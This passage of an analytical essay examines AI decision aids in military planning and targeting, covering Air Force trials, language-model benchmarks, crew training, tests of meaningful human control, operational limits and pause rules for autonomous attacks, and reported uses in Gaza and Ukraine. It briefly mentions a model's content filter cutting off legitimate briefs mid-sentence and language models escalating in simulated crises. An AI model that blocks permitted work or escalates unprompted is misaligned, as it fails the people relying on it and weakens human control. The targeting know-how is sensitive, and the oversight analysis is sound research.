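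The most striking result came from the third trial, where 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human crews' plans. However, the Air Force scored the plans itself, and it compared the best tool with human crews in general. It would have been fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and given them an hour for unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Participants worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. Under pressure, they often forgot what they had read in about 20 pages of briefing documents. The company behind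 the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and "translated all the narratives" for its software beforehand.

Real crews also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, so the result is still useful. It suggests that software is good at keeping track of which missile works against which target. But a crew doing its usual job with its own data would probably do better than 48%. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

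The trial also did not measure usable options. At 97%, nine or ten out of ten plans would work, but if all ten send the same bomber up the same valley at different heights, the commander has only one option. The published results do not include how many plans were distinct or how long each would have remained available. Future trials could easily record both.

In the May 2026 trial, the Air Force linked three tools in a chain. The first recommends actions against a target, the second ranks capabilities for each action, and the third adds the supporting forces (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in about 73% of cases. The first tool limits the other two, because an action it leaves out never reaches the commander. The Air Force was still analysing the data when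 DefenseScoop reported on the trial. A later sprint added changes to the rules of engagement partway through, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or viability.

### Research systems and fairer scoring

Researchers scored plans more carefully around 2002, when they tested a planning aid called CADET. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five brigade attacks without knowing whether a computer had helped to make them. They saw very little difference between CADET's plans and those of human staffs, who typically needed about 16 person-hours per plan, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016). The researchers had typed the handwritten human plans into spreadsheets so that the officers could not recognise them. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*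 (2016) describes how the researchers also made versions of the human plans that looked machine-generated, which can show whether judges mark a plan down for its appearance.

The Air Force could copy this method cheaply. However, the human staffs started from assigned sketches of a course of action, so the experiment tested how well CADET filled in a plan and provided little evidence about how well it could find new plans.

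In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo, and a version of it that reads images, to write whole plans for a battle in a modified computer game. For each variant of the system, they simulated five plans ten times each, using the game's own scoring. One human expert played the same battle 15 times. The best variant, which had received two rounds of human feedback, scored 3.4% below the expert on average. It also lost more friendly units.

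The extra losses may come from a lack of options during the battle. COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, and the unit followed it to the end, while the expert could redirect units throughout. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this explanation but did not test it separately. If they are right, a planner gains little from writing a plan in seconds unless someone can also change it during the fighting.

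The newest test covers the work that comes before planning. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models the documents for ten invented crises and asked them to define the problem, as a military staff would. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the answers. Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with the majority of four human planners on 78% of verdicts, excluding ties.

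The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58% for facts a document stated outright and 33% for judgements the model had to infer. The models did best on limits the orders imposed (72%) and much worse on the information the commander would still need (31%) and on decision points, the moments when she has to choose (38%). In the village example, a brief with these weaknesses would correctly describe the clinic and the vehicle but leave out that the pilots can turn away for only another nine minutes.

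About 60% of the failures were omissions, which are hard to notice in fluent text. No human staff wrote a brief for comparison, so we cannot tell from the 62% figure whether the models are worse than people, and a tired staff might do no better.

### How a list narrows the choice

A commander who picks from a list of plans accepts the list's omissions. The first plan she sees can also influence her too much, because people tend to adjust a starting point when they should look for an alternative, which psychologists call anchoring. Henley reports that First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third Air Force trial, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and good foundations to build on. Building on such a plan is a sensible way to save time if its basic idea is sound. But if the software proposes an attack when the best plan is a detour, refining the attack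 will not lead the commander to the detour.

The Air Force's published results don't show how much the order of the plans affects a crew's choice. Testers could measure this by showing several crews the same three plans in different orders and comparing their choices. If the order matters, the software can display the plans side by side in random order, or prompt the crew to sketch an idea before showing any plans.

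A model also leaves out options it cannot represent. COA-GPT's instructions require it to give every friendly unit one of two commands, either to move somewhere while fighting any enemy on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit, so no unit can wait, hide or withdraw without fighting. The game also deducts ten points whenever a unit retreats across a bridge it has already crossed. The human expert had the same two commands, so the comparison was fair, but in real use the commander would never see the missing options.

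Some options are missed because of language models' weaknesses. In experiments at the US Army War College, the models lacked reliable computation, real geospatial reasoning and reliable long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Finding a detour that keeps a ridge between the pilots and the SA-22's radar requires geospatial reasoning, so a model may miss it or suggest a route exposed to the radar. Suppliers can also remove options unintentionally. In MA-Bench, Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief on one crisis and four of five on another, mid-sentence and without explanation.

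"Do nothing" is the easiest option to leave out, because the software is built to generate actions. The designer should include holding fire, waiting for information and calling off the mission on every list, and describe them in as much detail as the attacks. A grey button marked "Cancel" looks more like a way to close the window than a real choice, so the list should spell out what each of these options entails, as in "Wait 5 minutes: you lose the attack in the open and keep the detour and the long-range missile."

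The order of the list depends on what the software is set to maximise. *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* (Simpson) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a big one. This preference hardly matters in Go. At the village, the software puts the attack first if it ranks plans by the chance of destroying the vehicle, but may put the detour first if it ranks them by the chance of bringing the pilots home. Someone has to choose between these goals before the mission, and that decision should not be left to whoever writes the code.

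Simpson is more interested in the opposite danger, that people reject an excellent plan because it looks wrong. AlphaGo's most famous move shocked the commentators, and the program estimated the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000, but the move helped win the game. Simpson expects military software to suggest similarly surprising moves. A commander who follows her own judgement instead can defend her decision afterwards, but she may have given up a decisive advantage.

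The comparison overstates what the software can do in war, because Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and AlphaGo could practise by playing against itself thousands of times. In war, a strange plan may simply contain the kind of subtle error that the Air Force found. A commander who can abort a plan halfway can more safely try a strange one, so being able to change course may help creative planning more than having many more suggestions.

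### Agents that write the list

The United States now wants to produce such lists continuously. The Pentagon announced a project called Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. An agent is software that carries out tasks for a user. The project's agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Three regional commands are partners in the project, which builds on Palantir's software for Maven.

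The Pentagon's assurance that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself also covers Agent Network, but it does not address the choices made earlier in the process. If the agents read 5,000 reports and turn six into options, they have largely determined what the commander will consider. Annett and Giordano's objection to last-minute approval, in Breaking Defense, applies here too. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

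The promised seconds also cover only the machine's work. An operator who needs 2 minutes to check a recommendation still needs 2 minutes, and faster agents will lengthen her queue. The department says it will test the network rigorously, but its announcement includes no error rates. It would help if an analyst read a daily random sample of the reports that the agents did not turn into options. If the sample regularly contains things the commander should have known, the list of options is too narrow.

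### Language models in simulated crises

A plan can escalate a war even when every attack in it is lawful. In one MA-Bench crisis, dated October 2026, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while preparing plans for regime change, which need separate approval. Havana, Moscow and Beijing can present the protection as the start of an invasion if a staff mixes the two operations. The experts therefore required a brief to point out the tension and keep the operations apart. The model has to infer this judgement, and overall the models passed only a third of the items that required such inference.

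In 2025, Drinkall ran simulated crises in which several AI agents took turns, so that each move changed the situation for the others. He counted attacks on civilian objects and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, and estimated the civilian casualties that the models accepted. Because the models differed so much, he concludes that choosing one means choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

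The three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, are now old. His measures of escalation count harmful attacks but not how often a model paused, withdrew or offered talks. A test of newer models should include those moves as options and have experienced officers play the same crises. Otherwise, a high rate of escalation could reflect the scenario more than the model.

Another concern comes from a series of simulated dogfights Simpson describes, which an AI pilot won 5–0 partly by flying straight at its opponent and firing. Air forces forbid this move in training because it is so dangerous, but the AI had no life to lose. An opponent who faces such moves in a real crisis may conclude that the other side has decided on war.

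### Whether speed keeps options open

Supporters of faster decisions argue that the slower side loses its options. In the US targeting doctrine of April 2026, AI is expected to shorten the time from detecting a target to shooting at it and to "increase the tempo of operations", according to a report carried by NDTV. The village example partly supports this view, because a staff that needs 6 minutes cannot choose the first plan.

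The opposing argument is that when both sides speed up, both lose options, above all the option of finding out what the other side is doing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Blue and Red are in a standoff. Each can see when the other begins to prepare an attack, which would arrive 20 minutes later. The threatened side needs 5 minutes to launch its aircraft. That leaves 15 minutes to learn whether the preparations are only an exercise, enough for a 12-minute call between the two headquarters. If software speeds up one side's preparations so that its attack would arrive after 8 minutes, the other side has only 3 minutes left and cannot complete the call.

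| Who speeds up | Blue's time to ask | Red's time to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Only Blue | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Both | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

Both arguments fit the table. If only Blue speeds up, Red no longer has time for the call, and if Red catches up, Blue doesn't either. A side without time for the call must either leave its aircraft on the ground and risk losing them, or launch them and risk that the other side mistakes the launch for an attack, which could start a war that neither government wants.

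Attacking faster never gives Blue more time to ask questions. Blue would do better to get its aircraft off the ground in 3 minutes, which would give it 2 more minutes for questions without taking any from Red. Strong aircraft shelters could give it hours. Speed in defence is therefore much less dangerous than speed in attack, although the other side may struggle to tell them apart when the same software does both.

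The example assumes that people will use the time they have and that the call will help, but Red could lie. Supporters of speed could also reply that if a government expects its opponent to get faster anyway, staying slow won't preserve the time for the call. They are right about that, which is a reason to agree on limits with the opponent as well as to buy software.

A wargame with human players could test this dispute. Organisers would randomly make both teams in each pair fast, both slow, or one of each, and give them ambiguous incidents in which the organisers know whether an attack is coming. They would count the usable options each team still had when it decided, and the attacks on opponents who had not planned to attack. The results would favour the supporters of speed if slow teams lost options only against fast ones and mistaken attacks were no more common between two fast teams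 than between two slow ones. They would favour the critics if mistaken attacks were more common between two fast teams.

Henley reports Ohlund as saying that the Air Force's experiments now include game theory and problems without a perfect answer, so giving an opposing crew the same software would be a small step. Records from real crises would be better evidence, because players in an experiment know that nobody will die. The records would have to show when each side received a warning, when it decided, which options had expired by then, and whether anyone used the minutes saved by the software to make a phone call.

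## Training crews and testing whether their control is real

A commander can have good information, several usable plans and time to choose, and still approve whatever the software ranks first because she has never seen it fail. Training can show her how it fails, but only a test can show whether she uses what she learned. If a crew never contradicts its software, an observer can't tell whether the software is always right or nobody is checking it.

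### Practice with a system that fails

Crews can get most of this experience in a digital twin, a software copy that has the real system's screens and controls but takes its data from a simulation. Instructors can put the crew above the village, blow dust across the camera image, add dummy launchers or cut the link to the remote carrier. The copy has to fail as often as the real system and in the same ways. In the earlier detector example, only 28% of the camera's marks were right, so a crew that had practised with a copy whose marks were nearly always right would trust the real ones far too much.

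Letting people experience a few failures works better than warning them about failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong, although the training did not completely remove the problem.

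In a fictional case from the European Defence Agency, a drone operator has to decide whether to rely on the drone's autonomous mode, which she is using in the field for only the third time. The agency wants training to cover what the drone does if it loses its target, since it might look for the same vehicle again or pick another one. Operators should learn this in a simulator, because they can no longer intervene after the signal drops.

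Crews also need drills without AI. The UK defence ministry's policy directive, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), calls it essential for training to include unusual cases that strain the team and force it back to older ways of working. How often crews need such drills depends on how fast they forget. Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined studies of skills that people had stopped using and found almost no loss within a day, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. People lost more skill at tasks that mainly required thinking than at physical ones.

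Casner and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern when they put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. For the crew at the village, this suggests that steering a camera by hand is a poor drill if the software has already shown them where to point it. The crew should have to find and identify the SA-22 without the software's help.

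Neither study gives a drill interval for weapons crews, but a force can measure its own. Suppose a crew needs 4 minutes to find the vehicle unaided just after training, 5 minutes two months later and 7 minutes after four months. If the mission plan allows 6 minutes, the crew needs a drill about every three months.

The best evidence that simulated fighting helps in real fighting comes from the air war over Vietnam, before military AI. In the first half of that war, the US Navy shot down two to three enemy aircraft for each one it lost in air combat. It then opened the Topgun school, where pilots fought instructors who imitated enemy aircraft and tactics. When the air war resumed, the Navy's ratio rose to about twelve to one. The US Air Force, which had not introduced comparable training, stayed near two to one. The Navy had also improved its missiles, and there were few fights, so training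 may not explain the whole difference. No comparable record seems to exist for crews who trained with AI.

### Virtue as a trained habit

Koch wants soldiers to rehearse moral dilemmas in a digital twin before a mission. He thinks obeying the law and achieving the mission's goals don't resolve every dilemma. Uncrewed aircraft at least partly remove one, because no pilot has to weigh his own survival against a civilian's. But the commander may still have to choose between the mission and the people in a village. Koch relies on soldierly virtues in such cases. Aristotle thought people become brave by doing brave things, and Koch treats the proper handling of biased or partly opaque software as a habit soldiers can acquire the same way.

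Habits are useful in practice because they take almost no time. An operator who has 16 seconds to veto a launch cannot weigh moral principles, but she may look at the second sensor out of habit before she touches the approval button. But a wrong habit works just as fast. If every rehearsed dilemma ends with holding fire, the crew may hold fire while a launcher prepares to shoot at the pilots. Instructors should therefore vary the right answer and include cases on which experienced officers disagree.

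Moral judgement can be easy to shift. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they could sacrifice soldiers, civilians or some of each. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million. After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians.

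Thirty cadets changed their answer after an adviser's recommendation, and the robot adviser was about as persuasive as the human one. The adviser then recommended the opposite, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

The experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because somebody asked again. It shows what a trained habit would have to withstand, but it doesn't refute Koch, because the three months consisted of work such as checking targets and analysing threats, with no training in resisting bad advice. A force could test his idea directly by having half its crews rehearse dilemmas, then giving all the crews the same bad advice a month later.

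### A test plan in six steps

Testers should first write down which decisions people are supposed to control. At the village, these include approving an attack, stopping one and turning the pilots away. For each decision, the plan should state who makes it, what she has to know, the latest moment she can act and what counts as a failure. For example, a target with invented figures could require the commander to stop nine out of ten attacks on a wrong vehicle within 15 seconds of seeing the evidence. The UK MoD requires such performance targets for AI components. Crews need them just as much, because without a target, testers are tempted to call any result good enough.

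The next step is to build scenarios, both realistic and hostile. Some should fall well within the conditions the system was designed for, some at the edge and some outside. For hostile scenarios, a team of officers should play the enemy and get credit for every deception that works. Realistic scenarios also need long periods when nothing happens, since a crew that expects an event every two minutes will be unusually alert.

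In the third step, crews do the task with and without the aid, and half of them start without it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns research work, adds AI working alone to this comparison. Testers can easily add this condition for a weapon by letting the software's recommendations through without human approval. It is also the most direct check on whether human control is real. If the software alone attacks 12 wrong vehicles in 100 and the crew with the software also attacks 12, the crew's approval has not reduced the number of wrong attacks.

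Such comparisons are possible. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that researchers have run human, mixed and AI-only teams in NeoCITIES, a simulation of police, fire and hazardous-material crews. But tests with skilled people are expensive. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) suggests keeping them mainly for systems close to deployment and using cheaper substitutes for the team while the design is still changing.

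In the fourth step, testers plant errors in the software's output. They should copy errors the system has actually made, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. Some should be false labels, such as a lorry marked as a radar, and others should be omissions, such as a real launcher left unmarked.

The share of recommendations that are wrong also affects how well a crew catches errors. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on airport screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If a fifth of the recommendations are wrong in a test but only one in a hundred is wrong in service, the crew will probably catch a smaller share of the errors in service. A test with a realistic share of errors would need thousands of recommendations, so testers could plant many errors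 in one part of the test and very few in another, then compare the results.

The fifth step is measurement, and the sixth is to test again after each change to the model or the crew. The UK MoD requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, partly because a retrained model can lose abilities. Replacing two experienced operators can change a team as much as new software does. A quick retest can detect only large changes. If a crew caught 30 of 40 planted errors before an update and 26 of 40 after it, chance could easily explain the difference. To reliably detect a real drop from 75% to 65%, testers would need about 330 planted errors in each test.

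### What the usual measures miss

Most of these measures can make poor control look good:

| Measure | How testers obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask questions (SAGAT) | It partly tests memory |
| Workload | Ratings on six scales (NASA-TLX) | People who have stopped checking may report little work |
| Decision time | Time from recommendation to response | A fast answer may be expert or careless |
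| Override rate | Share of recommendations that the crew rejects | It depends on how good the recommendations are |
| Experienced control | Questionnaires and interviews | People may feel in control without having any |

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), people answer questions such as where the vehicle is and which sensor produced its label. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), researchers froze a game every minute and asked each participant 48 questions in total. So many questions can teach people what to remember for the next freeze. An officer may also know the answer and fail to act on it, or not know it because she can look it up in a second. The experiment also included a short quiz on what the AI would do in a given situation, which seems useful because an operator who cannot predict the software will struggle to stop it in time.

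With NASA-TLX, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. They usually do this afterwards, when they may remember the worst moments better than the rest. The ratings are better for comparing two versions of a screen with the same crew than for deciding whether a crew is overloaded.

Decision times are more informative when testers separate them by the quality of the AI's recommendation. A crew that takes 20 seconds over clear cases and 40 over doubtful ones is probably checking the recommendations, while a crew that takes 5 seconds over both probably isn't.

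*Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025) counts how often people overrule the AI in a simulated emergency. Suppose two crews each reject 20 of 200 recommendations, but the first crew's software made 20 mistakes and the second's made 60. The first crew could have excellent control and the second poor control, even though their override rates are the same.

Researchers at TNO found that the feeling of control can be misleading. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), experienced ambulance nurses worked with software to assign patients during a simulated pandemic with too few places for everyone. They felt in control when they quickly saw the consequences of decisions, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. This is a problem for any plan that relies on limits set before a mission, because the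 officer who sets them may never see what they led to. A test should therefore include that officer and show her the results.

The nurses also made little use of the software's explanations during the task, but afterwards told the researchers they found them useful. Testers should record what people open on the screen as well as asking what they liked.

### Thirty of forty errors caught

In the next example, also with invented figures, a crew reviews 200 recommendations, including 40 wrong ones that testers planted. The crew rejects 30 of those 40, or 75%. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for the crew's true rejection rate runs from roughly 60% to 86%. Catching 120 of 160, also 75%, would narrow the interval to roughly 68% to 81%.

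These intervals assume that each error is a separate test of the crew. If the 40 errors are four mistakes, each repeated ten times, a crew that recognises a mistake once will recognise the repeats, and the real uncertainty is much greater. The intervals also apply only to this crew, so finding out how crews in general perform requires testing more of them.

A high catch rate can also come from a habit of saying no, so testers have to count how many of the 160 correct recommendations the crew rejects:

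| Crew | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Ability to tell them apart (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 40 (75%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | About 2 |
| B | 30 of 40 (75%) | 120 of 160 (75%) | 0 |
| C | 36 of 40 (90%) | 40 of 160 (25%) | About 2 |

Crews A and B catch the same number of errors, but B rejects three quarters of the AI's outputs whether they are right or wrong, and could do as well by rejecting the same share at random.

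Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators, puts a number on this difference. It calculates

d′ = z(wrong recommendations rejected) − z(correct recommendations rejected),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For crew A, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.95, or about 2. For crew B, the two terms are equal and d′ is zero. The calculation assumes that the evidence for right and wrong recommendations varies in a similar, bell-shaped way, which is only roughly true.

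Crew C catches more errors than crew A because it rejects recommendations more readily. Its d′ is about the same, so it is no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Whether its caution is an advantage depends on the mission. At the village, where the commander can send the pilots around the vehicle, caution does little harm. On a ship under missile attack, rejecting a quarter of the correct recommendations could lose the ship. A commander can shift a crew from A's behaviour towards C's by changing its orders, but improving d′ requires better training, information or displays.

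### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose a force tests the stop function of an autonomous weapon 300 times and it works every time. The failure rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. At 95% confidence, the trials therefore rule out rates above about 1% but none below it. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the force would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

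If a weapon fails to stop 1% of the time, and crews have to stop it 1,000 times in a war, it would fail to stop about ten times. That may be acceptable if there is a second safeguard, such as an interceptor that the operator can still divert. Without one, those failures could result in ten airliners being shot down.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If 250 of the trials took place in clear air and 50 under jamming, the failure rate under jamming could be nearly 6%. If testers ran the same 30 scenarios ten times each, they may have little more than 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 10%. Strictly speaking, an update to the stop function resets the count to zero, but engineers who can show that it left the relevant code unchanged have a good argument for keeping some of the old evidence.

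### What published frameworks ask for

Van der Waa and colleagues proposed three measures of meaningful human control: whether people experience control, whether the team's behaviour complies with written rules, and whether it matches those people's own moral values. Two years later, van Diggelen kept the first and third but replaced compliance with "moral ability", which is whether the person has enough expertise, time and awareness to decide well. This makes the measures better suited to detecting when the time allowed for a veto is too short to use. But compliance is the easiest to check from a recording, so a force should measure all four.

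Van Diggelen's group tested its approach with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot. Some said that control should not add to their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they did not know what the robot was doing out of sight. The researchers turned both comments into requirements for the next design. Eight people are far too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to find problems the designers had missed.

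Heijnen and colleagues, also at TNO, want developers to check the trained people and the software as one system. They call for regular reviews afterwards, because people, software and surroundings all change. Their methods also include resilience training to reduce the effects of traumatic experiences.

| | TNO | JSP 936 | European Defence Agency annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | Research methods | Binding ministry policy | Fictional case study |
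| Training | For a particular system, and for resilience | Limits, unusual cases and work without AI | Limits, and what happens after control is lost |
| Testing | Control, values and ability to decide | Targets, conditions of use and their edges, with users involved | Should include the operator |
| After a change | Regular reviews of the whole system | Tests of old and new behaviour | New training as the AI's behaviour changes |

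The British policy is the most useful of the three for writing a contract because it distinguishes what teams must do from what they should do. It also requires independent data for a model's final check, which a separate team carries out. It would make sense to apply the same rule to crews, so that someone other than their instructors chooses the planted errors. None of the three documents seems to specify how many errors a crew must catch. The UK MoD asks for confidence that matches the risk and lets each programme set the number.

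It also allows programmes, where existing performance is acceptable, to show that AI is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. This is reasonable for route planning, but AI can improve overall performance while doing dangerously worse in some settings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a force carries out 800 attacks in open country and 200 in villages. Without AI, it hits 40 wrong targets in the open and 10 in villages. With AI, it hits 20 in each. The total falls from 50 to 40, but the number in villages doubles. A programme should therefore have to meet the standard separately wherever civilians are likely to be present.

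### Whether anyone can simulate a war

Nobody in a simulator expects to die, and officers playing the enemy may not think of the tricks a real enemy would use, so some veterans would say such a test proves nothing about war. The objection is strongest for decisions about whether to start a war. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, point out that such decisions are rare and usually involve a new enemy. Nobody can check what would have happened if a government had decided differently. Only a handful of leaders ever use the software, too few for developers to test two versions of a screen against each other. Müller and colleagues contrast this with decisions about how to use force within a war, which armed forces understand much better and rehearse constantly.

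The decision about the suspected SA-22 belongs to the second kind. A simulator can reproduce its screens, deadlines and sensor errors well, and if the crew has been awake for twenty hours, their fatigue is real. It reproduces fear least well. The UK MoD requires trials with human participants to follow its research rules, which limits what testers may put crews through.

Because of that gap, passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If rested operators in a quiet room need 25 seconds to stop a launch and the system gives them 16, they will also be too slow when they are afraid. A test can also rule out a screen on which most crews miss a lost link, or an approval step that does not reduce the number of wrong attacks the software would make alone. Some failures are less conclusive because people may be careless in a simulator, where nothing is at stake. Testers can check whether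 these failures persist by repeating the test with crews whose next posting depends on the result.

Operators should have to pass exercises with time to spare. In the earlier example, an operator needed 20 seconds to examine a target in an exercise and perhaps 40 on the third night of an attack. If the mission allows 30 seconds, she would pass the exercise but be too slow during the attack. Before the ship sails, the force should either require operators to finish within 15 seconds in the exercise or give each operator fewer targets.

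## Supervising the system in war and answering for its actions

A crew that passes its exercises with time to spare has shown that it can control the system under conditions the testers chose, but in a war the enemy sets many of the conditions. Before each mission, a force therefore has to decide how much the system may do by itself and how people will notice if it stops behaving as it did in the tests.

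GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Dutch government launched, proposes operational, spatial and temporal parameters for military AI. Suppose that the air force sends four remote carriers to hunt SA-22s in the hills behind the village and lets them attack without asking. The frigate's captain also gave authority in advance, but she was defending a ship. This commander has chosen to attack, so she can afford stricter limits. With invented figures, they might be:

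| Limit | Setting | Who may widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 8 by 8 kilometres, excluding the village | Headquarters, with fresh images of the added ground |
| Duration | Two hours | Headquarters |
| Target type | SA-22s with a score of at least 98%, from three kinds of sensor | Nobody during the mission |
| Number of attacks | Four | The commander, after an analyst outside the crew has checked the results |
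| Age of information | Someone has checked every nearby building within the past week | Nobody during the mission |

Anyone on the crew may narrow a limit on the system immediately, but widening one requires someone outside the fight, because a commander who is behind schedule has the strongest reason to widen it and the least time to think about it.

The limit on attacks does little while the scores are accurate. At a score of 98%, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of four attacks hits the wrong vehicle. The limit matters if all three kinds of sensor misidentify a local type of crane lorry, because somebody then checks the results after four attacks instead of forty. The limit must also apply to all the carriers together. If each of the four carriers stores the full limit of four and they all lose contact, they can make 16 attacks, so the commander should allow each carrier one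 attack.

### When to pause

A commander who waits for a wrong attack before pausing the system will usually pause it too late. If the error rate has risen from 2% to 10%, the first wrong attack after the rise will be, on average, the tenth attack, and somebody still has to recognise that it was wrong.

The detector's marks can give an earlier warning. In the earlier example, the camera marked 68 of 1,000 vehicles as hostile on average, and chance alone would hardly ever push that number above 90. Forty dummy launchers would raise it to about 106, so a rule that stops automatic attacks at 90 marks would take effect before the first shot. Ten dummies would not trigger the rule, because they would raise the number only to about 78.

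Automatic attacks should also stop if the sensors disagree more often than they did in tests, if the operator's queue grows faster than she can clear it, or if anyone reports civilian casualties. An enemy could fake a casualty report to make the carriers pause. This would delay the force by a few minutes while an analyst looks at the images, which is acceptable when the attack can wait. On the frigate, a complete pause could lead to the loss of the ship, so a narrower automatic mode should keep running that shoots only at objects faster than 600 metres per second.

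The crew then has to continue by hand. If the carriers were handling 60 marks an hour and each of the crew's two operators can check 20, then 20 marks an hour go unchecked during a pause. A commander who knows this will hesitate to order one, so the force should add a third operator or send fewer carriers. Somebody should have to name the cause of the pause before it is lifted, since the marks may fall back below 90 only because the enemy has moved the dummies.

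### What the log cannot show

The records described earlier cover single attacks. Supervisors also need to know which limits were in force, who changed them, when the system paused, how long each image stayed open on the operator's screen and which marks nobody checked. A copy of the records should go to storage that neither the crew nor the manufacturer can edit. Someone outside the chain of command should review a sample every day, before headquarters renews the carriers' authority.

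But a log records only what the sensors detected and the crew believed. If the software mistook a crane lorry for a launcher and the operator agreed, the entry looks like a successful strike. Reviewers therefore need evidence from outside the system, such as later satellite images, hospital records and accounts from local people. A force that relies only on its own logs will probably underestimate how many errors it makes.

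### Target recommendations in Gaza

Armed forces rarely publish such logs, so evidence from recent wars comes mostly from official statements, leaks and outside investigators. In November 2023, Israel's army said on its website that it uses software called the Gospel to recommend targets for analysts to check.

The more serious allegations concern Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians at its peak. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They did so even though a sample had suggested that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the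 war the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check whether each target meets the conditions in law and in the army's orders.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described its rules and the officers described what people did under pressure. An army can require an independent examination and still give its analysts too little time for one. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while 20 minutes each would take more than 12,000 hours. If the officers are right, human control failed, because analysts who check only a target's sex will catch a wrongly marked woman but miss every wrongly marked man.

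One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering that threshold widens the system's limits as much as enlarging the area does, but it can look like a technical setting. By contrast, the officers described the accepted number of civilian deaths as a human decision, and more accurate software would not have changed it.

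Outsiders do not know how many of the marked people the army attacked, how many of those were civilians, or how review times differed between units. Records of how long each file stayed open would settle much of the dispute about the 20 seconds, but the army has not released them.

### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link to a small attack drone just before it reaches its target. Terminal guidance solves this by letting the operator mark a target on her screen and having software steer the drone the rest of the way. Both sides use it. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS wrote in 2025 that AI guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. No independent test of those figures seems to be public.

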